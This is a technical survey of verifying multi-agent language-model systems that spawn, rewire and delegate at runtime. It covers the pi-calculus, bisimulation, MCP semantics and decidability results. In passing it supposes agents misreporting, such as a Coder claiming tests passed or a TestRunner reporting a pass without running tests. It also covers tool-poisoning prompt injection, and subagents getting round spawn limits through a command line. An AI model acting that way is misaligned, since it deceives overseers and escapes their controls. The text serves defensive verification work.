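# Verifying AI agent systems whose structure is created at runtime

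## Agent systems that change their own structure

In current AI engineering, a multi-agent system is a group of programs built on language models that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages about it. Some of these systems change their own structure while they work. For example, one program may start another, connect it to a third and give it access to some files. The system that finishes the task then differs from the one an engineer designed or a reviewer approved. This complicates verification (showing by proof or by checking that a system has a stated property), because most verification methods start from a fixed description of the system.

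The basic unit of these systems is the *agent*, a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act and send messages. On each turn, the model reads the task and the results so far, then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to edit a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model starts another agent in the same way, by requesting a tool. The new agent is a *subagent*, and the agent that started it is its *parent*. An *orchestrator* is an agent that plans the work, hands out parts of it and combines the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends trying this arrangement first for most uses.

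In product documentation, "agent" can also mean a configuration. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, for example, uses "agent" for a model, its instructions and its tools, and "session" for the running instance. For verification, the agent is the running instance, so two copies started from one configuration are two agents.

A system's *structure* is the set of agents that exist, the channels that connect them, and the authority each agent holds. A *reconfiguration* is any change to this structure during a run.

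### The release team

For example, a team of five agents might prepare new versions of a piece of software. The code has a main branch, which customers receive, and a working branch, where the team develops changes. Merging copies a change from the working branch into the main branch. All five agents may read the code, but their other rights differ.

| Agent | Role | Rights at the start |
|---|---|---|
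| Orchestrator | Plans the release, hands out tasks, collects results | Holds the whole budget of 100 units; may start agents and open channels |
| Coder | Writes the changes | May write to the working branch; may spawn Helpers |
| TestRunner | Runs the test suite on a change | May run tests |
| Security scanner | Searches a change for vulnerabilities | May run scans |
| Committer | Merges changes that have passed | May merge, and is the only agent that may |

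A unit of budget stands for a fixed amount of paid model use. At the start, the Orchestrator has a one-way channel to each of the other four agents, and each of them has one back, making eight in total. The other agents cannot reach one another directly.

*Spawning* changes which agents exist. The Coder finds that a change touches both the login code and the billing code, and starts a Helper for each. The team now has seven members, including two Helpers that aren't in any design document.

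*Rewiring* changes which agents can send messages to which others. Test results reach the Committer only through the Orchestrator, whose model may shorten or garble them. Anthropic warns that critical details often go missing after several such handoffs. So the Orchestrator opens a direct channel from the TestRunner to the Committer, which is probably an improvement. A direct channel from the Coder to the Committer would be just as easy to open, but it would let the Coder tell the Committer that the tests had passed when nobody had run them.

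*Delegation* hands over a task together with the authority to carry it out. The Orchestrator gives the Coder a bug to fix and 40 of the 100 units. The Coder gives the login Helper 10 of those units and the right to write only in the login directory. Granting fewer rights than the giver holds is called attenuation. Delegation can do harm even when it adds no agents or channels. If a Committer passes its right to merge to a Helper, the team's most important rule no longer holds, even though the list of agents and the map of channels are unchanged.

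In practice, a single tool call often creates a subagent, opens a channel for its report, and gives it a task and a set of tools.

### What current products allow

The limits on how agents create other agents can change quickly, as they have in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When subagents became able to start their own subagents in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) capped the chains at five levels to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". In July, Anthropic turned nesting off by default and capped the number of subagents running at once at 20, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). The default now allows three layers below the main conversation. The cap of 20 remains, users can change both limits, and there is no limit on the total number of subagents in a session. A safety argument written in July that relied on subagents being unable to start others would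 no longer hold on the default settings. OpenClaw, another agent program, allows five levels by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

Claude Code enforces its limit on subagent depth more strictly than its limit on the number of subagents. A subagent at the depth limit does not receive the tool that starts agents. A fork, which is a copy of the parent conversation, keeps the tool but gets an error when it uses it. A finished subagent that is resumed counts toward the cap of 20 but is not checked against it, so the count can exceed 20.

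OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now delegates more and needs less explicit requests to do so. The *Codex changelog* (2026) records in January that a session can start other conversations or send them messages. An earlier edition of *Subagents* described a system that started subagents only when the user asked, one level deep and six threads at a time by default. According to the current documentation, Codex also delegates when a project's instruction file or an installed skill (a package of instructions) calls for it, so a text file in the project can cause new agents to be created. ChatGPT Work, the sister product, may delegate unasked at its highest setting.

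The Codex app has let one thread start and message others since the summer. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes using this feature to build an orchestrator for each project, and later moving the work to Claude, where the current setup has another orchestrator above these. The firm's code repositories received 5,001 commits, or saved changes, in two weeks that autumn, and Groth is the only person working there. This is one developer's account, and the number of commits doesn't measure quality. Still, at about 357 commits a day, one person is not going to inspect each new arrangement of agents before it starts work.

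In a dynamic workflow, a model also writes the plan for coordinating the agents. Dynamic workflows have been in beta in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, since 9 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The agent writes a program that starts many agents in phases and passes results from one to the next, and the server runs it in the background. By default, the program may define new agents on the spot and write their instructions. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* states that no approval step comes before a run. Permission rules apply to the tools that the agents in a run call, but not to starting the run. A developer can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for approval, but nothing enforces the instruction.

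Developers who want tighter control can switch off agents created on the spot and list up to 20 agents that a workflow may use, each pinned to a version. This restores prior approval of the agents but not of the program that connects them, which is still new each time. In Claude Code, the same feature takes the form of a JavaScript script, which Anthropic recommends partly because people can read and rerun it.

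Agents in these products mostly inherit their authority from the agents above them. An agent that a workflow defines on the spot gets the same tools as the agent running the session, and the developer cannot restrict them for that one agent. All agents in a session also share one file system and one set of stored credentials. If the release team ran this way and its Orchestrator could merge, every agent defined on the spot could merge too. Claude Code lets the author of a subagent's definition restrict its tools and choose a stricter permission mode. But when the main conversation runs in a mode that skips most permission prompts, Claude Code ignores the stricter setting and runs the subagent in that mode too. Codex likewise applies the parent's current permission choices to a new subagent, even where the subagent's own file sets other defaults. A reviewer therefore cannot determine a subagent's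 permissions from its definition alone.

The channels between agents also change. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool may receive a list of the other named agents when it starts, but the list doesn't include agents named later. A new agent can also take over an old one's name. The software then blocks messages meant for the earlier holder, which prevents a misdelivery that could not happen in a fixed system. Anthropic's coordination guide also describes a message bus, a shared relay on which agents subscribe to topics. New agents can join and start receiving work without changing existing connections.

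Tools can change from outside the system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent list and use the tools on a server. The list can change during a run, and in MCP's software kit a server broadcasts such a change to all connected clients. The version dated 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) moved these notices to a single stream, on which a client gets only the types it has opted into. The protocol's *Notification Subscriptions* page adds that the server fulfils only the requests that match its declared abilities. So the scanning service that the Security scanner relies on could add a tool for editing code, and the scanner's authority might grow although no agent had spawned, rewired or delegated anything. A client that had not opted into the notices would see the new tool the next time it fetched the list.

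### Two sources of uncertainty

Even if the structure of the release team is frozen, nobody can predict what the Coder will write. It may misread the bug report or introduce a new fault. A second agent that reviews the work is only a partial remedy, because according to Anthropic's guide, a verifier told to check whether output is good, with no further criteria, will approve whatever it gets. The frozen structure still limits the damage, because it does not allow the Coder to merge.

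Even if every model's answer to every prompt were known, the system's structure could still change. To predict which agents will exist on a given day, an engineer would also need to know which bug reports will arrive and which tools the servers will offer.

The two uncertainties are linked because a model's output includes the requests to spawn, rewire and delegate. Ordinary program code then grants or refuses those requests, and people know how to reason about program code. Even assuming the model may output any request at any time, one can still prove some properties of the structures that can result. Claude Code's depth limit allows this kind of proof, but the instruction to wait for a go-ahead does not, because it depends on the model's compliance.

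Such a proof covers only changes that pass through the controlled gate. For example, a subagent without the tool for starting agents may still have a command line, which it can use to start a new session of the same program unless the permission rules forbid it.

### Traces, properties and two ways of checking

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of events in one run. In one possible trace of the release team, the Orchestrator delegates a bug to the Coder with 40 units, the Coder spawns a Helper, the Helper returns a change, the TestRunner reports a pass, and the Committer merges the change. Commercial systems already record events of this kind. For example, when a workflow run begins in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's event stream includes an event with the run's identifier, name and declared phases. The recorded order is not always the order in which things happened. In the same service,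 an agent can consult a second model for advice, and the advice may appear in the stream after the event that marks the end of the adviser's thread.

Properties come in several sorts, and the sort decides what a check can achieve.

- An *invariant* holds in every state the system can reach. "Only the Committer holds the right to merge" is one. Another is that the money spent and the budgets still in hand add up to 100 units.
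- A *safety property* is one whose violation shows after finitely many events. "No merge before the tests pass" is a safety property: once a trace contains a merge with no earlier pass, nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Invariants are safety properties that concern one state at a time, whereas the merge rule also needs some memory of the past.
- A *liveness property* asserts that something will eventually happen, such as "every task gets an answer". No finite trace can refute it, because the answer might be the very next event. Adding a deadline ("within ten minutes") turns it into a safety property, and this is often what engineers do.

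*Static verification* proves that a property holds in all possible runs before the system runs, so it needs a description of everything the system might do. In *runtime verification*, a program called a monitor checks the trace of the actual run against a formal specification as the run proceeds. The monitor needs only the run's events, not a description of the system, but its verdict applies only to that run, and it may never reach a verdict on a liveness property that has no deadline.

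Claude Managed Agents uses a small static check to limit delegation to one level. The service rejects an agent at save time if its list of subagents includes another agent with its own delegation settings, so the limit holds for listed agents before any session starts.

### Counting the structures

The obvious way to extend static verification to a changing system is to check each structure it might take. In a system of five named agents, each agent may have a one-way channel to each of the other four, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible channels. Each channel is either open or closed, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 communication graphs. Checking them all at one second per graph would take about twelve days.

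A million cases is manageable, since programs that check finite systems routinely go through far more. But the number of graphs grows rapidly as agents are added. With one Helper there are six agents, 30 possible channels and 2^30 graphs, just over a billion, which would take 34 years at the same pace. A second Helper brings the figure to 2^42 graphs and about 139,000 years. These figures count only the channels. The table above also names four rights to act on the code: writing to the working branch, running tests, running scans and merging. If each of the original five agents may or may not hold each right, there are 2^20 combinations of rights. Multiplied by the 2^20 graphs for those agents, this makes 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible structures before the team has spawned any new agents.

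The number of possible structures grows very quickly when agents can spawn other agents. If every agent starts four others, down to five levels below the root (the depth that Claude Code allowed in June and OpenClaw allows by default), the tree holds 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 agents. These agents have 1,861,860 possible one-way channels between them, and since each channel can be present or absent, the number of possible graphs has more than 560,000 digits. A cap of 20 agents at a time keeps the whole tree from running at once, but without a cap on the total, new agents can replace finished ones for as long as the session lasts. Checking one structure also means examining all the runs that can take place within it.

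There are too many possible structures to approve one by one, but some properties can still be proved. The team's rules make many of these structures unreachable, and many others differ only in which Helper is which. More importantly, one argument can cover many structures at once. Exactly half of the 1,048,576 graphs, 524,288 of them, lack a channel from the Coder to the Committer. If the team starts without that channel and no permitted change can open it, no structure the team ever has will contain it, and proving this doesn't require listing the structures.

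Three bodies of work, all older than language-model agents, deal with systems whose parts nobody can list in advance. Process calculi for mobile systems, of which the pi-calculus is the best known, are mathematical notations that treat creating a process and passing on a channel as ordinary steps of a computation, so a proof can cover structures that do not exist yet. Runtime verification turns a written specification into a monitor that checks the events of a run, whatever structure produced them. The engineering of self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration in response to its circumstances, contributes methods for testing a proposed change before it takes effect and for making the change while the system is running.

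## The pi-calculus as a model of agents that create agents and channels

A process calculus defines every step that a system of communicating programs can take next, so people can prove properties of all its runs. In older calculi, such as Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), messages cannot carry channels, so a process can never gain access to a new one. *A Calculus of Mobile Processes, I* (Milner, Parrow and Walker, 1992) removed this limit, building on earlier work by Uffe Engberg and Mogens Nielsen. In its pi-calculus, processes send each other only channels, which the receiver can then use.

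The calculus contains only names and processes. A name stands for a channel or a piece of data. A process may stand for an agent, a tool server or a piece of ordinary code. (The 1992 paper uses the word "agents" for all processes.)

### The operators

Six forms are enough to describe the release team.

- 0 does nothing. A Helper that has delivered its report and stopped is 0.
- x̄⟨y⟩.P sends the name y on channel x and continues as P. If c is the channel to the Coder, the Orchestrator hands over bug b with c̄⟨b⟩.O, where O is whatever the Orchestrator does next.
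- x(y).P waits for a name on x, puts it in place of y throughout P, and continues as P. The Coder waits for a task with c(t).C.
- P | Q runs P and Q in parallel. The team at the start is five processes in parallel.
- (νx)P, read "new x in P", creates a name that only P has. In (νm)(Committer | Main), the Committer shares a private channel m with Main, the process that guards the main branch.
- !P stands for an unlimited number of copies of P in parallel, as *A simple proof of the coincidence of observational and labeled equivalence* (2025) puts it. With !s(x).H, each message on s starts another Helper.

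Milner and colleagues also include a choice P + Q, a test [x = y]P that continues as P only if x and y are the same name, and a silent step τ.P. They use recursive definitions for repetition and derive replication from them. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) instead derives recursion from replicated receives.

One rule drives the computation:

x̄⟨y⟩.P | x(z).Q → P | Q{y/z}

Here Q{y/z} is Q with y in place of z. The send and the receive happen in a single step, so a sender waits until another process is ready to receive. To model a product that queues messages, one adds a process that acts as the queue, or uses the asynchronous version of the calculus, where nothing may follow a send.

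Spawning is an instance of this rule. The Coder creates a private channel a and sends it to the source of Helpers:

!s(x).H | (νa)(s̄⟨a⟩.C) → !s(x).H | (νa)(C | H{a/x})

This single step creates a new Helper and a private channel between it and the Coder. The source remains, so the Coder can repeat the request with another new channel and get a second Helper, which has no private link to the first. The description on the left stays the same length however many Helpers the Coder starts, so a proof about it can avoid the count of structures in the previous section.

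*µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026), a calculus for agents, cannot express the Coder's request because it has no rule that adds an agent or a channel. It starts from a fixed finite set of agents and a fixed set of channels because it is designed for small devices with little memory and power. Mallick and Chebolu prove that messages never use more than the available resources.

### Sending a private channel

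Suppose the Orchestrator has created a private channel k to a tool server K and wants to give a Helper access. The Orchestrator already shares a channel o with the Helper:

(νk)(ō⟨k⟩.O | K) | o(x).H

The parentheses after νk mark the scope of k, the part of the system that has the name. At this point the Helper is outside that scope.

1. A restriction may widen to take in a process that does not mention the restricted name. Since k does not occur in H, the system is the same as (νk)(ō⟨k⟩.O | K | o(x).H).
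2. The Orchestrator and the Helper can now communicate on o. The Orchestrator continues as O, and the Helper continues as H with k in place of x.
3. The result is (νk)(O | K | H{k/x}).

Milner and colleagues call this *scope extrusion*. It models the appearance of a new link, which here lets the Helper reach K for the first time. In CCS, the set of channels a process can use never grows.

If H already used another channel named k, the private k would first get a new name, so the two channels would stay distinct. In the calculus, a new name never collides with an old one, whereas agent names in Claude Code can collide.

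The calculus lets a process keep using a name after sending it, so whether the Orchestrator keeps its access depends on how O is written. If k no longer occurs in O, the scope can shrink again to give O | (νk)(K | H{k/x}), and the access has moved from the Orchestrator to the Helper.

No process outside the scope can send or receive on k until a process inside sends k out. This guarantee holds whatever else runs alongside the system, including agents that do not exist yet.

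This approach gives a short proof of the team's most important rule, that only the Committer can merge. Milner and colleagues distinguish the name a process communicates on from the name it sends. Suppose that the code of the Committer and of Main uses m only to communicate on, and never sends it. A message can contain m only if a process that has m sends it, and neither of them does. So no other process ever receives m, however many Helpers the Coder starts and however the Orchestrator rewires the team. A reviewer can check this by reading only the code of those two processes. If the Committer can start processes of its own, the reviewer must read their code too, because the Committer could write m into it without sending any message.

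In a real system, m would be something like a password, which a model might print by mistake. The proof applies to such a system only if ordinary program code holds the password and keeps it out of the model's text.

The calculus also lets agents share channels more freely than an engineer might want. A Helper that receives k can pass it on to any agent it can reach, because no operator grants the use of a channel without the right to share it. An engineer can instead limit what each channel allows. Parrow's *An Introduction to the π-Calculus* treats names as access rights and gives the example of a printer with several links that make it do different things. A server can then give different links to different clients. Similarly, K could have one channel for reading and another for writing, and the Orchestrator could send the Helper only the read channel.

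Any agent that has k can receive on it as well as send, so a Helper could collect requests that other agents meant for K. Milner and colleagues chose not to separate the right to send from the right to receive. Several later calculi separate them by permanently giving the receiving end of each channel to one process, a property that *Wiring the Pi-calculus to Denotational Semantics* (2026) calls locality. The release team's one-way channels need a rule of this kind.

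### Taking access back

The pi-calculus has no operator that removes a name from a process that has received it. To be able to revoke access, the Orchestrator has to plan for it. Instead of k, it sends the Helper a new channel f, and it places a forwarder between f and k:

F = f(y).k̄⟨y⟩.F + r(z).0

The forwarder either receives a request on f, passes it to the tool server on k and starts again, or receives a signal on r and stops. The Orchestrator keeps k and r private. After the Orchestrator sends the signal, the Helper still has f, but no process is receiving on it, so any further request waits forever. If the Helper has shared f with other agents, they lose access to the tool server at the same moment.

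This version has a weakness. Once the forwarder has accepted a request, it cannot react to r until K takes the request. If K is busy or broken, the Orchestrator has to wait as well. The repair is to offer the signal in both places:

F = f(y).(k̄⟨y⟩.F + r(z).0) + r(z).0

Now the Orchestrator can also cancel a request that the forwarder has accepted but not delivered, though it still cannot undo one that K has already received. If K answers a request by sending the Helper a new direct channel, perhaps to deliver a long result in parts, that channel keeps working after the forwarder stops. Revocation is complete only if K never sends such channels or if each of them has a forwarder too.

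### When one component can replace another

Adding a forwarder should not change what the team can do, as long as nobody switches the forwarder off. Stating this exactly requires a definition of "the same behaviour", and the standard one is *bisimulation*, which compares the steps two processes can take. The label α on each step is a receive, a send, the send of a private name, or τ, which stands for communication inside the process and is invisible to an outsider.

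A relation between processes is a *strong bisimulation* if, whenever P and Q are related and P can take a step α to become P′, Q can take a step with the same label to become some Q′ related to P′, and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. Any private name in a label must be new to both processes. P and Q are strongly bisimilar if some strong bisimulation relates them.

A *weak bisimulation* disregards silent steps. Q may match a visible step with the same step, preceded and followed by zero or more silent steps. It may match a silent step with zero or more silent steps.

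Both definitions are stricter than comparing traces. Suppose one Committer accepts a change and then lets the Orchestrator choose between merging and cancelling, while another decides at the moment of acceptance which of the two it will allow. In the calculus, these are written accept.(merge + cancel) and accept.merge + accept.cancel. They have the same traces, so a monitor that reads only traces cannot tell them apart, but they are not bisimilar because the second may refuse to cancel after accepting. Amadio makes the same point with two vending machines.

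Whether adding the forwarder preserves behavior depends on how the tool server K handles requests. If K starts a new copy of itself for every request, so that it is always ready, then K behind a forwarder is weakly bisimilar to K without one, but not strongly bisimilar, because the forwarder adds a step between f and k. If K handles one request at a time, even weak bisimilarity fails, because the forwarder can accept a second request while K is still working on the first. The Helper can then continue earlier than it could with a direct connection.

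Bisimilarity is useful in practice because parallel composition and restriction preserve both kinds, as Amadio proves. If two tool servers are bisimilar, then two systems that differ only in which server they use are bisimilar too, whatever other agents they contain and whichever channels are private. An engineer can therefore replace one server with the other without re-examining the rest of the agents.

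Choice is one of two other contexts that can break weak bisimilarity. The processes merge and τ.merge are weakly bisimilar, but merge + cancel and τ.merge + cancel are not. The first sum offers both actions until one is taken. The second can silently take the internal step τ, which looks harmless but commits it to merging and removes the chance to cancel.

Two processes that behave the same can behave differently after a receive, because the receive can make two channel names refer to the same channel. Milner and colleagues give the example of x̄ | y, which sends on x and receives on y in parallel. As long as x and y are different channels, it is strongly bisimilar to x̄.y + y.x̄, which does the same two things in either order. But if y is a placeholder for a channel to be received, that channel may be x. The two halves of the first process can then communicate with each other, a step the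 second process doesn't have. Similarly, a Helper that sends its report on one channel and waits for instructions on another might read its own report as an instruction if both channels turn out to be the same.

One component can replace another in any context only if the two are strongly bisimilar under every substitution of names. If weak bisimilarity is used instead, the two must also remain equivalent when any third process is added to each as an alternative. Amadio notes that it is enough to check finitely many substitutions, trying for each placeholder the names that occur in the two processes and one new name. Milner and colleagues give equations that suffice to prove every true strong bisimilarity between processes with finite behaviour. No such set of equations can be complete for processes that can recur without limit.

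Weak bisimilarity also ignores endless silent activity and spending, both of which matter for agents. A Helper that may keep calling its model forever before it answers is weakly bisimilar to one that simply answers, because the calls are silent. So the property "every task gets an answer" may hold for one component and fail for its equivalent. Similarly, a replacement that spends 30 units on calls can be equivalent to one that spends 10. An engineer who cares about the budget has to make the spending visible in the labels.

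### Sandboxes and other places

In the pi-calculus, a process has connections but no location, so it is awkward to model a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can run code without access to the machine around it. Luca Cardelli and Andrew Gordon introduced the *ambient calculus* in 1998 to describe places and movement between them. An ambient n[P] is a place named n with the process P inside, and ambients can contain other ambients. Three capabilities change the nesting. An ambient with "in s" can enter a neighbouring ambient s, one with "out s" can leave s, and a process with "open s" can dissolve the boundary of s.

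If s is a sandbox with contents R, the Helper enters it like this:

h[in s.H] | s[R] → s[h[H] | R]

The Helper moves with everything inside it. Messages pass only between processes in the same ambient, so the Helper can no longer exchange messages directly with the Orchestrator outside. Without the capability "out s", it cannot leave on its own. Another ambient that has the capability can still carry it out, or a process outside can release it by opening the sandbox, so a proof that the Helper is confined has to rule out both.

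Milner's later theory of *bigraphs* represents location and connection separately. A bigraph consists of two graphs on the same set of nodes. The place graph records which nodes are inside which others, and the link graph records which nodes are connected, regardless of location. If a Helper in a sandbox has a network connection to the outside, the place graph shows the Helper inside the sandbox and the link graph shows the outside connection. Rules can change either graph or both, so a rule for entering the sandbox can move the Helper and cut its old links in the same step.

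In Claude Managed Agents, two agents with no channel between them can still exchange information through their shared file system. A model that includes only the message channels would omit this exchange. To capture it, a pi-calculus model has to represent the file system as a separate process with a channel to every agent.

### Schlapbach's model of MCP

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) describes the tool protocol MCP in a calculus of this style. It compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a 2020 research framework in which a dialogue model reads a service's description at runtime and collects the details the service needs.

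SGD describes an action, such as booking a flight, as an *intent*. An intent has a name, a description, lists of required and optional details, and a flag t, which is true if the action is a transaction that needs the user's approval. Schlapbach's mapping Φ turns each intent into an MCP tool with the same name and description. It writes the details into the tool's schema, the machine-readable definition of the arguments, and drops the flag.

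The main theorem states that every SGD process is strongly bisimilar to its translation, with SGD's "invoke" and MCP's "call" counting as the same action. The rules for a successful booking give these steps:

SGD: Intent –invoke→ Execute –execute→ Result

MCP: Tool –call→ Validate –τ→ Execute –execute→ Result

After the first step, SGD has reached Execute and MCP has reached Validate, so a strong bisimulation would have to relate these two. Execute can carry out the booking at once, but Validate can only take the silent step that checks the arguments. Choosing another relation doesn't help, because a call to the tool always leads to Validate, so the theorem is false as stated.

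Weak bisimulation allows for the extra step, but the theorem still needs two conditions. First, the arguments must match the schema, because MCP checks them against it, while the SGD rule checks only that the required details are present. If the schema allows the airports ZRH, JFK and LHR and the request contains "Paris", SGD goes ahead and MCP reports an error. Second, the action must not need approval, because the SGD rule requires approval before executing a transaction, while the translated tool runs without it.

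The mapping also has a smaller error, which is that it translates Execute into a form called ToolCall. The MCP rules have no step for ToolCall, and the proof uses an MCP version of Execute instead. If this is corrected and the two systems' error messages are treated as equal, an intent and its tool are weakly bisimilar under the two conditions.

The lost flag matters more than the silent step. In Schlapbach's example, a tool named delete_user permanently deletes an account. Its schema does not show that a person should approve the call, so translating the tool back into SGD leaves t undefined. According to the paper, MCP also has no machine-readable way to declare how to recover from errors, which tools depend on which others, or how a person approves an action. MCP's 2025 specifications let a server attach optional hints to a tool, including one for destructive operations, but these hints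 do not require the client to ask a person for approval.

The paper proposes an extension, MCP+, in which each tool also declares its side effects, whether it needs approval, its possible failures, a short summary and its dependencies on other tools. For the release team, a merge tool would declare the side effect "write" and require approval. These declarations would be useful, but Schlapbach also states that MCP+ and SGD are fully equivalent, so that translating in either direction and back changes nothing. This claim fails too, because MCP+ has four values for side effects (read, write, delete and none) and SGD has only the true-or-false flag. A tool marked "delete" becomes an intent with t true, which translates back to a tool marked "write". MCP+ also keeps MCP's resources (read-only content), which the paper itself shows have no counterpart in SGD.

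Neither of the paper's two formal languages lets one process send a channel to another. So despite their pi-calculus notation, they cannot express scope extrusion, and a proof about them doesn't cover agents that connect to new agents. Schlapbach lists multi-agent systems, tools whose definitions change at runtime, and checking the proofs by computer as future work.

One argument in the paper carries over well to the release team. Schlapbach models a tool that writes data as a process that receives the call, then receives the approval, and only then executes. Because a process works through its steps in order, execution can never come before approval. The Committer can use the same pattern:

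(νp)(TestRunner | q(v).p(w).[w = v]m̄⟨v⟩.0)

The Committer receives a request on q to merge the change v, waits on p for the name of a change that has passed the tests, and merges only if the two names match. The channel p is private to the TestRunner and the Committer. If neither ever sends p to another agent, no other agent can report a pass. The Coder can then have a direct channel q to the Committer, since it can request a merge but cannot report a pass.

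### The content of a decision

The TestRunner in this formula is also an agent, and its model might report a pass without running any tests. The proof establishes only which agents can report a pass, so the report may still be false.

A process calculus represents a model's decision as an internal choice, τ.P + τ.Q. The process silently becomes P or Q, and nothing outside it can influence which. A proof about such a process has to cover both branches, so it holds whatever the model decides. But the calculus can't distinguish a correct bug fix from a harmful one, because it represents both as a name v that the Coder sends to the TestRunner.

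This limit applies to Schlapbach's analysis of *tool poisoning*, an attack in which a tool's description contains instructions meant for the model, such as to reveal passwords. The paper offers a proof that the attack is impossible if the system treats descriptions as plain text and never executes them. That rule stops a program from running the description, but a language model reads the description as part of its prompt and may follow the instructions in it. The harmful action then arrives as an ordinary tool call.

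*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a formal language with operations to send a prompt to a model, receive a reply, and copy or clear a conversation. The reply is a random sample from the model, and the language leaves its content open. It may itself be program code, which the system then runs. Each piece of data carries a label for whether it is secret and whether it comes from an untrusted source, and each step of the computation passes the labels on. The paper proves that data with a given label cannot influence results visible to an observer without access to that label, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

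Garby and colleagues also built a working agent this way and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in data. It resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. The language complements the pi-calculus because it describes conversations, not a changing network of agents. Its labels record only where data came from, so a faulty fix still counts as trusted if the Coder read only trusted files.

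## What can be decided when the number of agents has no limit

A person can prove in a few lines that only the Committer ever holds the merge channel. For larger systems, engineers prefer to automate such work, usually with a *model checker*. This program takes a property and a model of the system, which defines the possible states and the steps between them, and explores the states until it finds a violation or has visited them all. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the state graph and the length of the property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how to apply the method to language-model agents. A state records the progress of the task, the memory and the past tool calls, each action is a step, and the language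 model can be represented as an oracle that may give any answer.

If agents can spawn other agents without limit, this search may never end. Suppose each Helper is either working or finished. A team with n Helpers then has 2^n combinations of Helper states, which is finite. But the Coder can always start another Helper, so the system has infinitely many states. If none of them violates the property, the search goes on forever.

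### Why no program can settle every case

*On Hierarchical Communication Topologies in the pi-calculus* (D'Osualdo and Ong, 2016) restates the known result that the pi-calculus can simulate any computer program. Suppose the Orchestrator simulates some program and opens a forbidden channel only when that program halts. A checker that was right about every such team could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. So every automatic checker for the full calculus must sometimes run forever, give up or give a wrong answer.

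*Parameterised verification* means checking whether a property holds for every number of copies of a finite-state process. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can do this in general, even though each process has finitely many states.

A row of very simple agents can serve as memory. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre, 2026) studies trees of finite-state processes in which each process communicates only with its parent and its children. The paper's argument uses a machine that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. Such a machine can compute anything a computer can. The root of the tree runs the machine's program, and each counter is a branch below the root. For instance, each agent on a branch may be either full or empty, and the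 counter's value is the number of full agents. To add one, the root sends a message down the branch, and the first empty agent becomes full. Each agent needs only a few states, but a longer branch can hold a larger number. Deciding whether the root can reach an error state in a tree of some size is then equivalent to deciding whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for every such machine.

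*SoK* (2025), a paper on authorization for language-model agents, applies this kind of reasoning to a single agent. It argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action on an arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem, and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. The premise is reasonable for an agent with a command line, which can write and run any program. The conclusion doesn't follow, because undecidability only rules out a method that works for all systems. A proof about a particular system may still be easy, as it was for the merge channel.

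Engineers can also design a system so that it falls into a class for which an algorithm does exist.

### A fixed number of agents at a time

The simplest such class is the *finite-control* processes, which Mads Dam studied in the 1990s. In these processes, a repeating part may not split into parallel parts, so the number of agents never grows. The agents can still create new channels forever and pass them around. But each agent keeps only a fixed number of channels, so only finitely many structures remain after discarding the channels that no agent holds and ignoring the names of the rest. Ordinary model checking then works for both safety and liveness properties.

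The release team fits this class if it has, say, 20 slots for Helpers and each slot runs one Helper after another, even if the total number of Helpers is unlimited. Claude Code's cap of 20 subagents is too weak for this argument. According to Anthropic, the cap doesn't apply in sessions where a feature named ultracode is active. A finished subagent also keeps its whole history and can be resumed by other agents, so an accurate model has to include an unlimited number of finished subagents as sleeping processes. The argument would work if the software checked the cap at every start and resumption, and permanently deleted finished agents.

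### Unlimited agents on short paths

A larger class of systems allows any number of agents at once but restricts how they connect. Each state of a system can be drawn as a graph with a node for every agent and every channel, and an edge from each agent to each channel it knows. A simple path in this graph visits no node twice. A system is *depth-bounded* if one fixed number limits the length of the simple paths in every state it can reach.

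*On Boundedness in Depth in the π-Calculus* (Meyer, 2008) defines the class by how deeply the operators that create private channels are nested. If every state the system can reach can be written with at most k of these operators inside one another, no simple path uses more than 2^k − 1 channels. Conversely, a limit on the length of simple paths limits the nesting. The paper also shows that the class includes the finite-control processes.

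*Forward Analysis of Depth-Bounded Processes* (Wies, Zufferey and Henzinger, 2010) gives the example of a server that can create any number of clients. Each client knows the server's channel and its own reply channel, but no other client. A path between two clients has to go through the server's channel, and a simple path can do so only once, so all simple paths stay short and k is 2.

For depth-bounded systems, an algorithm can decide *coverability*, which asks whether the system can reach a structure that contains a given pattern, whatever else is present. The pattern might be an agent in an error state, or two agents that both hold the right to merge. Many safety properties have this form. The algorithm relies on two facts:

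- Adding agents to a structure never prevents a step that was possible before.
- In any infinite sequence of structures with bounded paths, some later structure contains an earlier one.

The search can therefore run backwards from the forbidden pattern. It computes the smallest structures that can reach the pattern in one step, then the smallest structures that can reach those in one step, and so on. It discards any structure that contains one it has already found. By the second fact, it eventually finds nothing new. The system is safe if its initial structure contains none of the structures found.

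This backward search requires the limit on path length to be known in advance. Wies and colleagues removed that requirement with a forward search algorithm. It searches larger and larger sets of structures for a violation, while also searching for a finite description that includes everything the system can reach. Such a description may mark a part as "any number of copies". In the server example, it consists of one server, any number of clients with a request pending and any number with an answer on the way. One of the two searches always succeeds eventually.

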